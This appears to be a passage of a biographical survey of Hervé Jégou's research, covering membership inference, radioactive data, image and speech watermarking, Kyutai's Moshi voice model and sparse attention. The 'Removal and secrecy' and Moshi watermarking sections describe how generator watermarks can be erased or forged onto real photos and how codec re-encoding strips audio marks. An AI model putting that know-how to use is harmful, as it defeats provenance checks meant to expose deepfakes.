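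Nobody can calculate τ(z) exactly, so the team mostly used one threshold for all images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, this was right 77.1 per cent of the time, against 73.9 per cent for an earlier method that trains imitation networks. Estimating a separate threshold for each image took 30 extra networks and raised accuracy only to 77.6 per cent. The theory does not guarantee that every practical test can ignore the parameters. In a small experiment with a simpler classifier and 400 images, an approximation that used the parameters was right 57.0 per cent of the time, against 54.4 per cent for the single threshold. Even so, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites the theoretical result as one reason for studying only attacks that don't use the parameters.

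Membership inference is weak evidence in a dispute, because a network may also have a low loss on images that merely resemble its training data. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) cites a position paper with a stronger claim in its title, that such attacks "cannot prove that a model was trained on your data".

### Radioactive data

In *Radioactive data* (2020), Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues got stronger evidence by marking the images before anyone trained on them. Training ignores patterns that do not help to classify an image, including ordinary watermarks, so they tied each mark to a category.

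An image classifier turns a picture x into a vector of features, φ(x). It also has a vector w for each category, and it picks the category with the largest inner product between w and φ(x). To mark a dataset, its owner draws a secret random direction u for each category. A program then adjusts the pixels of that category's images in small steps, using a network the owner already has, to minimise

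−⟨φ(x̃) − φ(x), u⟩ + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

where x̃ is the marked image, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term rewards moving the features towards u. The other two limit the changes to the pixels and the features. The program also simulates cropping, so that the mark survives the crops used in training. The labels stay correct, and the changes are too small to see.

Training on these images pulls the category's vector w towards u. The owner can test for this by calculating the cosine of the angle between w and u. If the network never trained on marked images, u is a random direction, and the cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of features. For ResNet-18, a small convnet with 512 features, the cosine would typically have a magnitude of about 0.04. A value of 0.2 or more would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The test combines the results for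 all 1,000 ImageNet categories into one p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong by chance, so slight shifts in many categories can add up to strong evidence.

The feature directions of a network trained from scratch do not correspond to those of the marking network. To align them, the team ran the same unmarked images through both networks and fitted a linear map between the two sets of features.

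The table gives the p-values for networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, where one per cent of the training images is about 12,800. The team made all the marks with a ResNet-18.

| Network tested | 1% of images marked | 2% of images marked |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, centre crops only | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-18, random crops | about 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| VGG-16 | 0.007 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DenseNet-121 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
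| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

Marking 1 per cent of the images was enough for detection in most cases, but not when ResNet-18 was trained only on centre crops. Random crops made detection easier, perhaps because they gave the network many varied examples that all shared the hidden direction. With 1 per cent marked, the network's accuracy changed by no more than it normally does between training runs.

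Detection was harder when the marking network had learned from different data. For photographs of places, marked with a network trained on ImageNet, the team needed to mark about 10 per cent of the images. Without access to the parameters, comparing losses on marked and unmarked images worked only when about 20 per cent or more were marked. Access to the parameters helps here, unlike in the membership inference result, because the owner knows which direction to look for, and it can be seen directly only in the parameters. An owner without the parameters who can obtain the network's full output probabilities can train a copy on them and test the copy, which worked with as few as 2 per cent of the images marked.

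Sablayrolles and colleagues called the method a proof of concept. They assumed that whoever trains the network takes no countermeasures, and thought that analyzing the features would probably reveal the marking direction.

### Watermarks in DINO's features

Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues used similar mathematics to mark single images in *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021). Here the network stays fixed, and the detector checks the image's own features for the secret direction. They chose a convnet trained with DINO, whose features change little when someone crops or recolours a picture.

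The simplest version says only whether a mark is present. Call the image's feature vector x and the secret direction a, with length 1. The detector reports a mark if

|⟨x, a⟩| > ‖x‖ cos θ

which means that x lies within an angle θ of either a or its opposite. In the 2,048 dimensions used here, two random directions are nearly always within four degrees of a right angle. A false positive rate of one in a million therefore allows θ to be as wide as about 84 degrees. In practice, the detector found no marks in 100,000 ordinary photographs and one in ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, about what the formula predicts.

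A program adds the mark by adjusting the pixels over 100 rounds. Before most adjustments, it randomly rotates, crops, blurs or resizes the image. It concentrates the changes in textured areas, where they are hardest to see. The team measured the damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are more alike. They set it to 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 1 per cent of the brightness range.

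At that quality, the detector found the mark in 95 per cent of images cropped to half their area, but in only 39 per cent of those cropped to a tenth. With features from a network trained on labels, the figures were 79 and 6 per cent.

A second version hides a 30-bit message, using one secret direction per bit, and reads each bit from the sign of the inner product with its direction. Without edits, 0.1 per cent of the bits were wrong. The error rate rose to 4.8 per cent after cropping to half the area and 28.9 per cent after cropping to a tenth, and no complete message survived the smaller crop. HiDDeN, a network trained specifically for watermarking, handled severe crops of small images much better.

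The method also takes more computation than HiDDeN, which marks an image in a single pass, and images with little texture are hard to mark.

### Active image indexing

A platform with an index of known images can look for copies without reading a hidden message. However, editing an image shifts its vector, sometimes into a cell of the index that the search does not visit. In *Active Image Indexing*, Fernandez, Douze and colleagues (2022) altered images to make their copies easier to find in an index that combines the inverted file with product quantization.

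The platform first indexes the original image as usual. A program then adjusts the pixels so that the image's vector moves closer to q, the approximation already in the index. It minimises

‖f(I) − q‖² + λ‖I − I₀‖²

where I₀ is the original image, I is the altered one, f turns an image into a vector, and λ is a weight. The platform publishes I instead of I₀. Edited copies of I then start further from the edge of the cell and closer to the stored code. Nothing in the index changes, so it can hold altered and unaltered images together.

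The main test altered 10,000 images in an index of a million. The index used eight-byte codes and was divided into 4,096 cells, and each search visited only one cell. Altering the images raised the share of edited copies for which the search ranked the right image first from 45 to 75 per cent, averaged over various edits. For cropped copies, the share rose only from 14 to 29 per cent. An exhaustive search with uncompressed vectors scored 99 per cent on average. Altering an image took about 40 milliseconds. The altered images, at about 44 decibels, were closer to the originals than those produced by the 2021 watermarking method.

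The team had chosen a crude index to make the effect visible. When the search visited 16 cells, the gain shrank to nine points (from 79 to 88 per cent). With 32-byte codes and a more thorough search, the gain was only two points (from 92 to 94). The method is therefore most useful when memory or time is very limited.

The method also depends on the particular network and index, so a platform that replaces either may need to alter its images again. Fernandez and colleagues warned that an adversary could remove the alteration. They expected the method to help platforms find violent or terrorist images and protect copyright, but acknowledged that it could also be used for political censorship. They judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

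### The Stable Signature

By 2023, image generators such as Stable Diffusion were public. Stable Diffusion's original code added a watermark after generating each image, and a user could turn it off by disabling one line. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) built the watermark into the generator itself. They wanted to let platforms recognise generated images and let providers trace misuse, such as deepfakes, to a particular user.

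The method is for latent diffusion models, which first generate a compressed version of an image, called a latent, and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. It changes only the decoder:

1. The team trains two networks together, following HiDDeN's design. One hides 48 bits in an image, and the other, the extractor, reads them back after cropping, resizing or compression.
2. They discard the network that hides the bits. They also adjust the extractor so that its output on unmarked images is close to 48 independent coin tosses.
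3. The provider picks a 48-bit signature and trains the decoder a little further. This training penalises wrong bits in the extractor's output and visible differences from the original decoder's images.

The last step uses 400 images and takes about a minute on one GPU. From then on, every image the decoder produces carries the signature.

To check an image, the provider counts how many of the 48 extracted bits match the signature. Edits can flip some bits, so the test has to accept imperfect matches. If an unmarked image gives random bits, the probability of 41 or more matches is

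[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656

or about 3.1 in 10 million, where C(48, m) is the number of ways to choose which m bits match. Accepting 40 matches would raise this to about 1.7 in a million. A provider who wants at most one false positive in a million therefore has to require 41.

On a platform that receives a billion unmarked images a day, this threshold would produce about 310 false alarms. The best detector the team knew of that didn't use watermarks would produce 10 million and find only half of the generated images.

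The calculation assumes that the extractor's bits are random for unmarked images. Before the adjustment in step 2, one bit had the value 1 for 95 per cent of these images. Afterwards, the most lopsided bit still had the same value for 68 per cent of them, so the assumption is not exactly true. But on ImageNet's training images, the measured false positive rate closely matched the formula, and was slightly lower at the strictest thresholds.

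Tracing users requires a stricter threshold. If each of 1,000 users has a generator with its own signature, an unmarked image has 1,000 chances to match one. Keeping the total risk below one in a million then takes 44 matching bits.

With a limit of one false positive in a million, the detector recognised over 90 per cent of generated images cropped to a tenth of their area. With a limit of one in a billion, it recognised 99 per cent of unedited images, 84 per cent of the cropped ones, and 65 per cent of those that had been cropped, brightened and JPEG-compressed. The tests used only centre crops, and the result depends on what the crop shows, since the extractor cannot read the signature from a patch of blue sky.

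Among 100,000 possible users, the test identified the right one for 98 per cent of unedited images and 40 per cent of images with the combined edits. It never identified the wrong user. The team had trained only 1,000 separate generators and added the remaining signatures without training generators for them.

The Stable Signature changes images more than the team's earlier methods did. The signal-to-noise ratio between marked and unmarked versions was about 30 decibels, or a typical pixel error of 3 per cent. Fernandez and colleagues considered this acceptable because nobody receives the unmarked version for comparison. They found the differences very hard to see, and a standard score for the realism of generated images barely changed. Adding the mark after generation with HiDDeN was slightly more robust, but HiDDeN's raw output bits were not random enough for the false-positive formula.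 The main advantage of the Stable Signature is that a user who receives the generator cannot simply switch the watermark off.

### Removal and secrecy

Fernandez and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks. It was difficult to remove the signature by retraining the decoder without spoiling the images. But someone with the generator's original, unmarked decoder and its matching encoder could erase the signature with little damage to the image. Someone with the extractor could do the same, and could also put another user's signature on a real photograph. Two users could combine their generators to confuse attempts to identify who had generated an image.

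They therefore stressed that the provider must keep the extractor private. This makes it harder to achieve one of their aims, letting news outlets and art platforms check images, because an outlet would have to send its images to the provider or be trusted with the extractor. Later research found that invisible image watermarks are "provably removable", in the words of a paper title that *FiLM-CAM* (2026) cites.

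### Later watermarks at Meta

Fernandez built chapters of his doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), on the three papers with Jégou. The thesis also extends radioactive data to language models. After the three papers, watermarking work at Meta expanded to other media and uses. AudioSeal (2024) hides a mark in speech, Video Seal (2024) marks video, and Watermark Anything (2025) can hide messages in separate parts of an image.

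Jégou left for Kyutai in 2023 and is not an author of any of these papers. He also did not co-write Meta's later papers on keeping watermarks readable after geometric edits and on hiding longer messages, according to the reference list of *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026). Fernandez worked on all of these papers, and Douze and Furon co-wrote *Watermark Anything*.

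These research papers do not establish what Meta uses in its products. The Stable Signature tests used an internal generator trained on licensed images. *Pixel Seal* (2025), another Meta paper without Jégou, comes closer to a product by comparing watermarks on 1,000 images generated by Meta AI, the company's assistant. One version of Video Seal recovered 98 per cent of the bits from unedited images and 69 per cent after combined edits. The researchers added these watermarks for the test, so the figures do not show whether Meta AI marks the images it gives to users.

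## Kyutai, speech models and the return to Meta, 2023 to 2026

Jégou left Meta in 2023 for Kyutai, a new non-profit laboratory in Paris for open AI research. Three backers launched it on 17 November: Xavier Niel's telecoms group iliad, Rodolphe Saadé's shipping company CMA CGM, and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Iliad and CMA CGM gave 100 million euros each, and the total came to nearly 300 million, according to Kyutai's press release.

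Kyutai planned to build large models that handle sound and images as well as text, publish the models and their code, and train doctoral students. Its first project, announced on launch day, was voice AI. Four of the six founding researchers, including Jégou, had worked at FAIR. The chief executive was Patrick Pérez, who had developed VLAD with Jégou.

Freedom to publish was one of Kyutai's main arguments in recruiting researchers, according to The Decoder's *French AI lab Kyutai secures 330 million and bets on open source*. The journalist Filloux (2024) reported in *Kyutai, le commando français contre l'IA américaine* that Kyutai paid much less than the large technology companies, could not offer share options and would not patent its work.

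Kyutai's launch profile of Jégou gives no job title. It credits him with inventing product quantization and founding Faiss, although he developed both with colleagues. Slides about the laboratory's first model, *Moshi* (2024), list him as "Chief Science Officer" alongside a "Chief Exploration Officer" and a "Chief Scaling Officer", so the titles may have been partly playful.

### Moshi

Kyutai first demonstrated its voice model, Moshi, on 3 July 2024. Filloux wrote that it replied so quickly it tended to interrupt. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues published the technical details that autumn in *Moshi* (2024). Jégou is the sixth of the paper's eight authors.

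Most voice assistants of the time used one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and another program to read it out. This took several seconds, lost the speaker's tone of voice, and required people to take turns. Moshi instead works directly on sound, represented as a sequence of tokens, the numbered units that a language model predicts one after another.

A codec called Mimi produces the tokens. It turns every 80 milliseconds of sound into a vector and compresses it with residual quantization. Product quantization cuts a vector into pieces, but residual quantization keeps it whole. It finds the closest entry in one list, subtracts that entry, looks up the remainder in a second list, and so on, so that each step corrects part of the error left by the previous ones. Mimi uses eight lists of 2,048 entries. Each entry's number takes 11 bits, and there are 12.5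 vectors per second, so speech takes

8 × 11 × 12.5 = 1,100 bits per second

This is about 350 times less than uncompressed 16-bit sound at the same sampling rate.

The team wanted the first of the eight tokens to reflect what a person is saying, so they trained it to match the output of WavLM, a self-supervised speech network. Initially, the other seven lists had to encode whatever the first list left over, which reduced sound quality. Défossez and colleagues therefore quantized the vector with the first list and, separately, with a chain of the other seven, then added the two results.

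Moshi's main network started as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that Kyutai had trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of English. The main network takes one step for every 80 milliseconds of audio, and a much smaller network predicts the tokens for that step one by one. This division reduces the number of steps the main network needs for five minutes of one person's speech from 30,000 to 3,750.

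Each step covers 17 tokens: eight for Moshi's voice, eight for the user's, and one for the text of what Moshi is saying. During a conversation, the program replaces the predicted user tokens with those from the microphone. Moshi can therefore process incoming speech while it is talking, and nobody has to mark where a turn ends. When Moshi is not speaking, its voice tokens decode to near silence. The text token comes first in each step and greatly improves the quality of Moshi's language.

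The model first trained on 7 million hours of audio. It then trained on 2,000 hours of telephone calls, with each speaker on a separate channel, to learn how people interrupt and talk over each other. After that, it learned to act as an assistant from more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversations.

The shortest possible delay is 160 milliseconds. Mimi takes 80 milliseconds to collect a piece of sound, and the model produces the seven acoustic tokens one step after the first token, which adds another 80. In practice the delay was about 200 milliseconds, compared with an average of 230 in human conversations across ten languages.

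### Copied recordings and failed watermarks

Défossez and colleagues also tested Moshi's safety. On ALERT, a collection of harmful requests, the text of its replies scored 83 out of 100, against 99 for GPT-4 and 75 for Mistral, an open model. They also checked whether Moshi would start to imitate the other speaker in 100 hours of generated conversation. Its voice stayed closer to its own earlier speech than to the other speaker's in 98.7 per cent of segments.

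The team then tested whether the model copied its training data, using a 16-second recording that occurred very often in the training set. Before it was trained for conversation, the model reproduced the recording in up to 0.19 per cent of 100,000 unprompted attempts. When given the first three seconds, it continued with the rest at least 98 per cent of the time. After the team removed frequent duplicates from the training data, the copying stopped, even with the three-second prompt. But they tested only this recording, so the model may still have copied others.

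In a footnote, the eight authors wrote that nobody can yet fully prevent such problems and that "part of the question is related to how generative AI is regulated". Jégou's papers from these years reveal little about his own views on regulation, AI risk or open research.

To find the duplicates, the team built a matching system similar to the image indexes from earlier in Jégou's career. It finds local peaks in a recording's sound spectrum and combines each peak with one before it and one after it into a short code. There are 2²⁶ (about 67 million) possible codes. An inverted file lists the recordings that contain each code, and two recordings match if they share enough codes with consistent timing.

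The same system can identify Moshi's speech if Kyutai stores the codes of everything Moshi generates. This works for the online demonstration, which Kyutai runs, but not for copies of the model that other people download. Speech from those copies would need a watermark.

The team first tried AudioSeal, Meta's watermark for speech. The table shows the average detection score over 1,000 generated recordings. A score near 1 means the detector finds a mark.

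| Recording | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Watermarked, unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Watermarked, with added noise | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Watermarked, after compression with another codec | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Watermarked, after compression with Mimi | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Encoding the speech with Mimi and decoding it again erased the mark completely. Codecs at such low bit rates discard whatever they do not need to reconstruct the sound, including an inaudible mark, so the mark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

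The second approach came from watermarks for text. As a language model generates each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to favour some tokens. A detector with the key can then check whether the favoured tokens occur more often than expected by chance. The detector has the exact tokens when it checks text, but for speech it has to recover them by running the codec again, which often gives different ones.

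When the team decoded Mimi's tokens into sound and encoded the sound again, 77 per cent of the first tokens came back unchanged, compared with 55 per cent of the second and 30 per cent of the eighth. Shifting the sound by 40 milliseconds, half the length of one step, lowered the rate to 48 per cent for the first token and 15 per cent for the eighth. The detector needs several correct tokens in a row to work out which choice the program favoured. Even without a shift, four consecutive first tokens would all come back unchanged only about a third of the time if the errors were independent.

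Using fewer preceding tokens makes detection more reliable but makes the generated speech much more likely to break down. Défossez and colleagues called the attempt a "negative result". They suggested marking only the first few tokens of each step, or training the codec to produce the same tokens after small changes to the sound. Marking the text would avoid the codec problem, but short conversations contain too little text, and the detector would need a reliable transcript.

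With any of these ideas, someone who downloads the model can still delete the watermarking code. The team thought it more promising to watermark the training data, so that the model learns to reproduce the mark. They compared one such method to radioactive data, a technique Jégou had helped develop in 2020.

At Kyutai, Jégou also worked on teaching an existing language model a new language without making it worse at the original one. A common method is to add small trainable layers, called adapters, to the model. *Neutral Residues* (2024) compares modified adapters with ordinary ones on five tests in English and French. At their best setting, the modified adapters averaged 47.1 in English and 43.6 in French. Ordinary adapters reached 43.5 in French, but at that setting averaged only 45.4 in English.

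### Back at Meta

Jégou was at Kyutai for little more than a year. The Moshi paper of October 2024 lists him there, and a paper dated 13 February 2025 lists him at FAIR, so he probably returned to Meta between those dates. A February 2026 paper also lists him at FAIR. Kyutai has continued without him, launching a laboratory in May 2026 for AI that acts in the physical world, according to Cyber Valley's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026).

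The February 2025 paper applies vector search inside language models. Its first author is Pierre-Emmanuel Mazaré, not Laurent Mazaré of Kyutai, and Jégou and Douze are the last two of its seven authors.

When a language model generates a word, its attention layers compare a query vector with a key vector for every earlier token. The model keeps these keys and their associated values in memory. In Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the keys and values take up 128 kilobytes per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Reading all the keys for each new token takes time, even though a few hundred of them receive most of the attention in most parts of the network.

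*Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues, 2025) treats the attention keys as a database and searches it with an inverted file. The method sorts the keys into 1,024 cells with k-means and visits only the most promising cells for each query. If the cells are equal in size, visiting 32 of them covers about 3 per cent of the keys.

The ordinary inverted file works poorly here, partly because the model rotates each key and query by an amount that depends on its position in the text. Similar content in different places can therefore end up in different cells. The team solved this by sorting the keys into cells before the rotation, while still using the rotated vectors to calculate attention.

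Second, queries and keys come from different calculations and occupy different regions of space. In one part of the network, the two groups lay on opposite sides of the origin, and a single cell could receive up to 10 per cent of the queries. The cell whose centroid is closest to a query may therefore not contain the keys that matter. For their method, SAAP, the team trained a small network to predict how a query's attention is spread over the cells, and the search visits the cells with the highest predictions.

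SAAP uses every key in the visited cells, which avoids the slow step of selecting the best ones. It always includes the first token and the latest 2,047, which tend to receive a lot of attention. It leaves the network's first layer unchanged. The language model itself needs no further training.

The table compares methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 visits for each search method. In the needle test, the model must find a short text hidden in a very long one. In the look-up test, it must find the value for a given key in a long list.

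| Method | Needle, up to 128,000 tokens | Needle, up to 500,000 tokens | Questions in English | Look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| First and latest tokens only | 9.1 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| K-means on rotated vectors | 95.5 | 69.3 | 25.4 | 4.4 |
| K-means before rotation | 100 | 98.7 | 29.6 | 4.4 |
| SAAP | 100 | 100 | 29.7 | 7.4 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary k-means came from sorting the keys before the rotation. The trained network added little on these tests, except on look-up, where SAAP still scored only a third of what full attention did. SAAP also read a larger share of the keys when the material was unlike the books it was trained on. It read 3.7 per cent for questions in English, but 47.8 per cent for a mathematics test made of long lists of numbers.

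For a text of 171,000 tokens, SAAP cut the time for one attention calculation from 50 to 18 microseconds. It did about 20 times less arithmetic, but the time fell by less because the program was less well optimised than the standard one and had extra overheads. SAAP does not reduce memory use, because it still stores all the keys, and it does not speed up the initial processing of the text.

RetrievalAttention, a rival method that uses a graph index instead of cells, lost about as little accuracy as SAAP relative to full attention. But building the graph for a text of 100,000 tokens takes several minutes, while SAAP prepares its index in a few seconds. The graph is therefore worthwhile only for answering many questions about the same text.

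### Short windows and image patches

*Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (Cabannes, Beck and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to limit memory, which is to give a model a precise short-term memory and a compressed long-term one. The model alternates layers that apply attention only to a window of recent tokens with xLSTM layers, which update a fixed-size memory as they process tokens. Jégou is the last of nine authors.

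They found that longer windows made the model worse at recalling distant information, even though the longest window gave the best score on the usual measure of text prediction. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the model can usually predict the next token from recent text alone, so the long-term memory gets too little training. But a window of 128 tokens lowered the average score on short tasks from 40.9 to 39.8. The team therefore chose one of the two lengths at random for each batch of training data, which gave good results on both short and long texts.

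Jégou also returned to vision transformers as a co-author of DINOv3 (2025), the successor to DINOv2. Long training can make some patch vectors in large vision transformers lose information about their own part of the image, because the network starts using them to store information about the whole image. DINOv3 counters this loss with Gram anchoring, an extra training term that preserves the similarities between patches.

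Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, tried changing the network instead. A vision transformer normally processes the class token, which summarises the whole image, with the same parameters as the patch tokens. The team, with Jégou as third of five authors, found that the layers that rescale the vectors before attention were already separating the two kinds of token. They gave each kind its own rescaling parameters, which made the network only 0.05 per cent larger. In a large DINOv2 model, the average score for outlining objects rose from 64.5 to 65.6, while classification accuracy fell from 85.4 to 85.1 per cent. Separating some of the early attention calculations as well raised the gain in outlining to as much as 2.2 points and made the network about 8 per cent larger, without increasing the computation per image.
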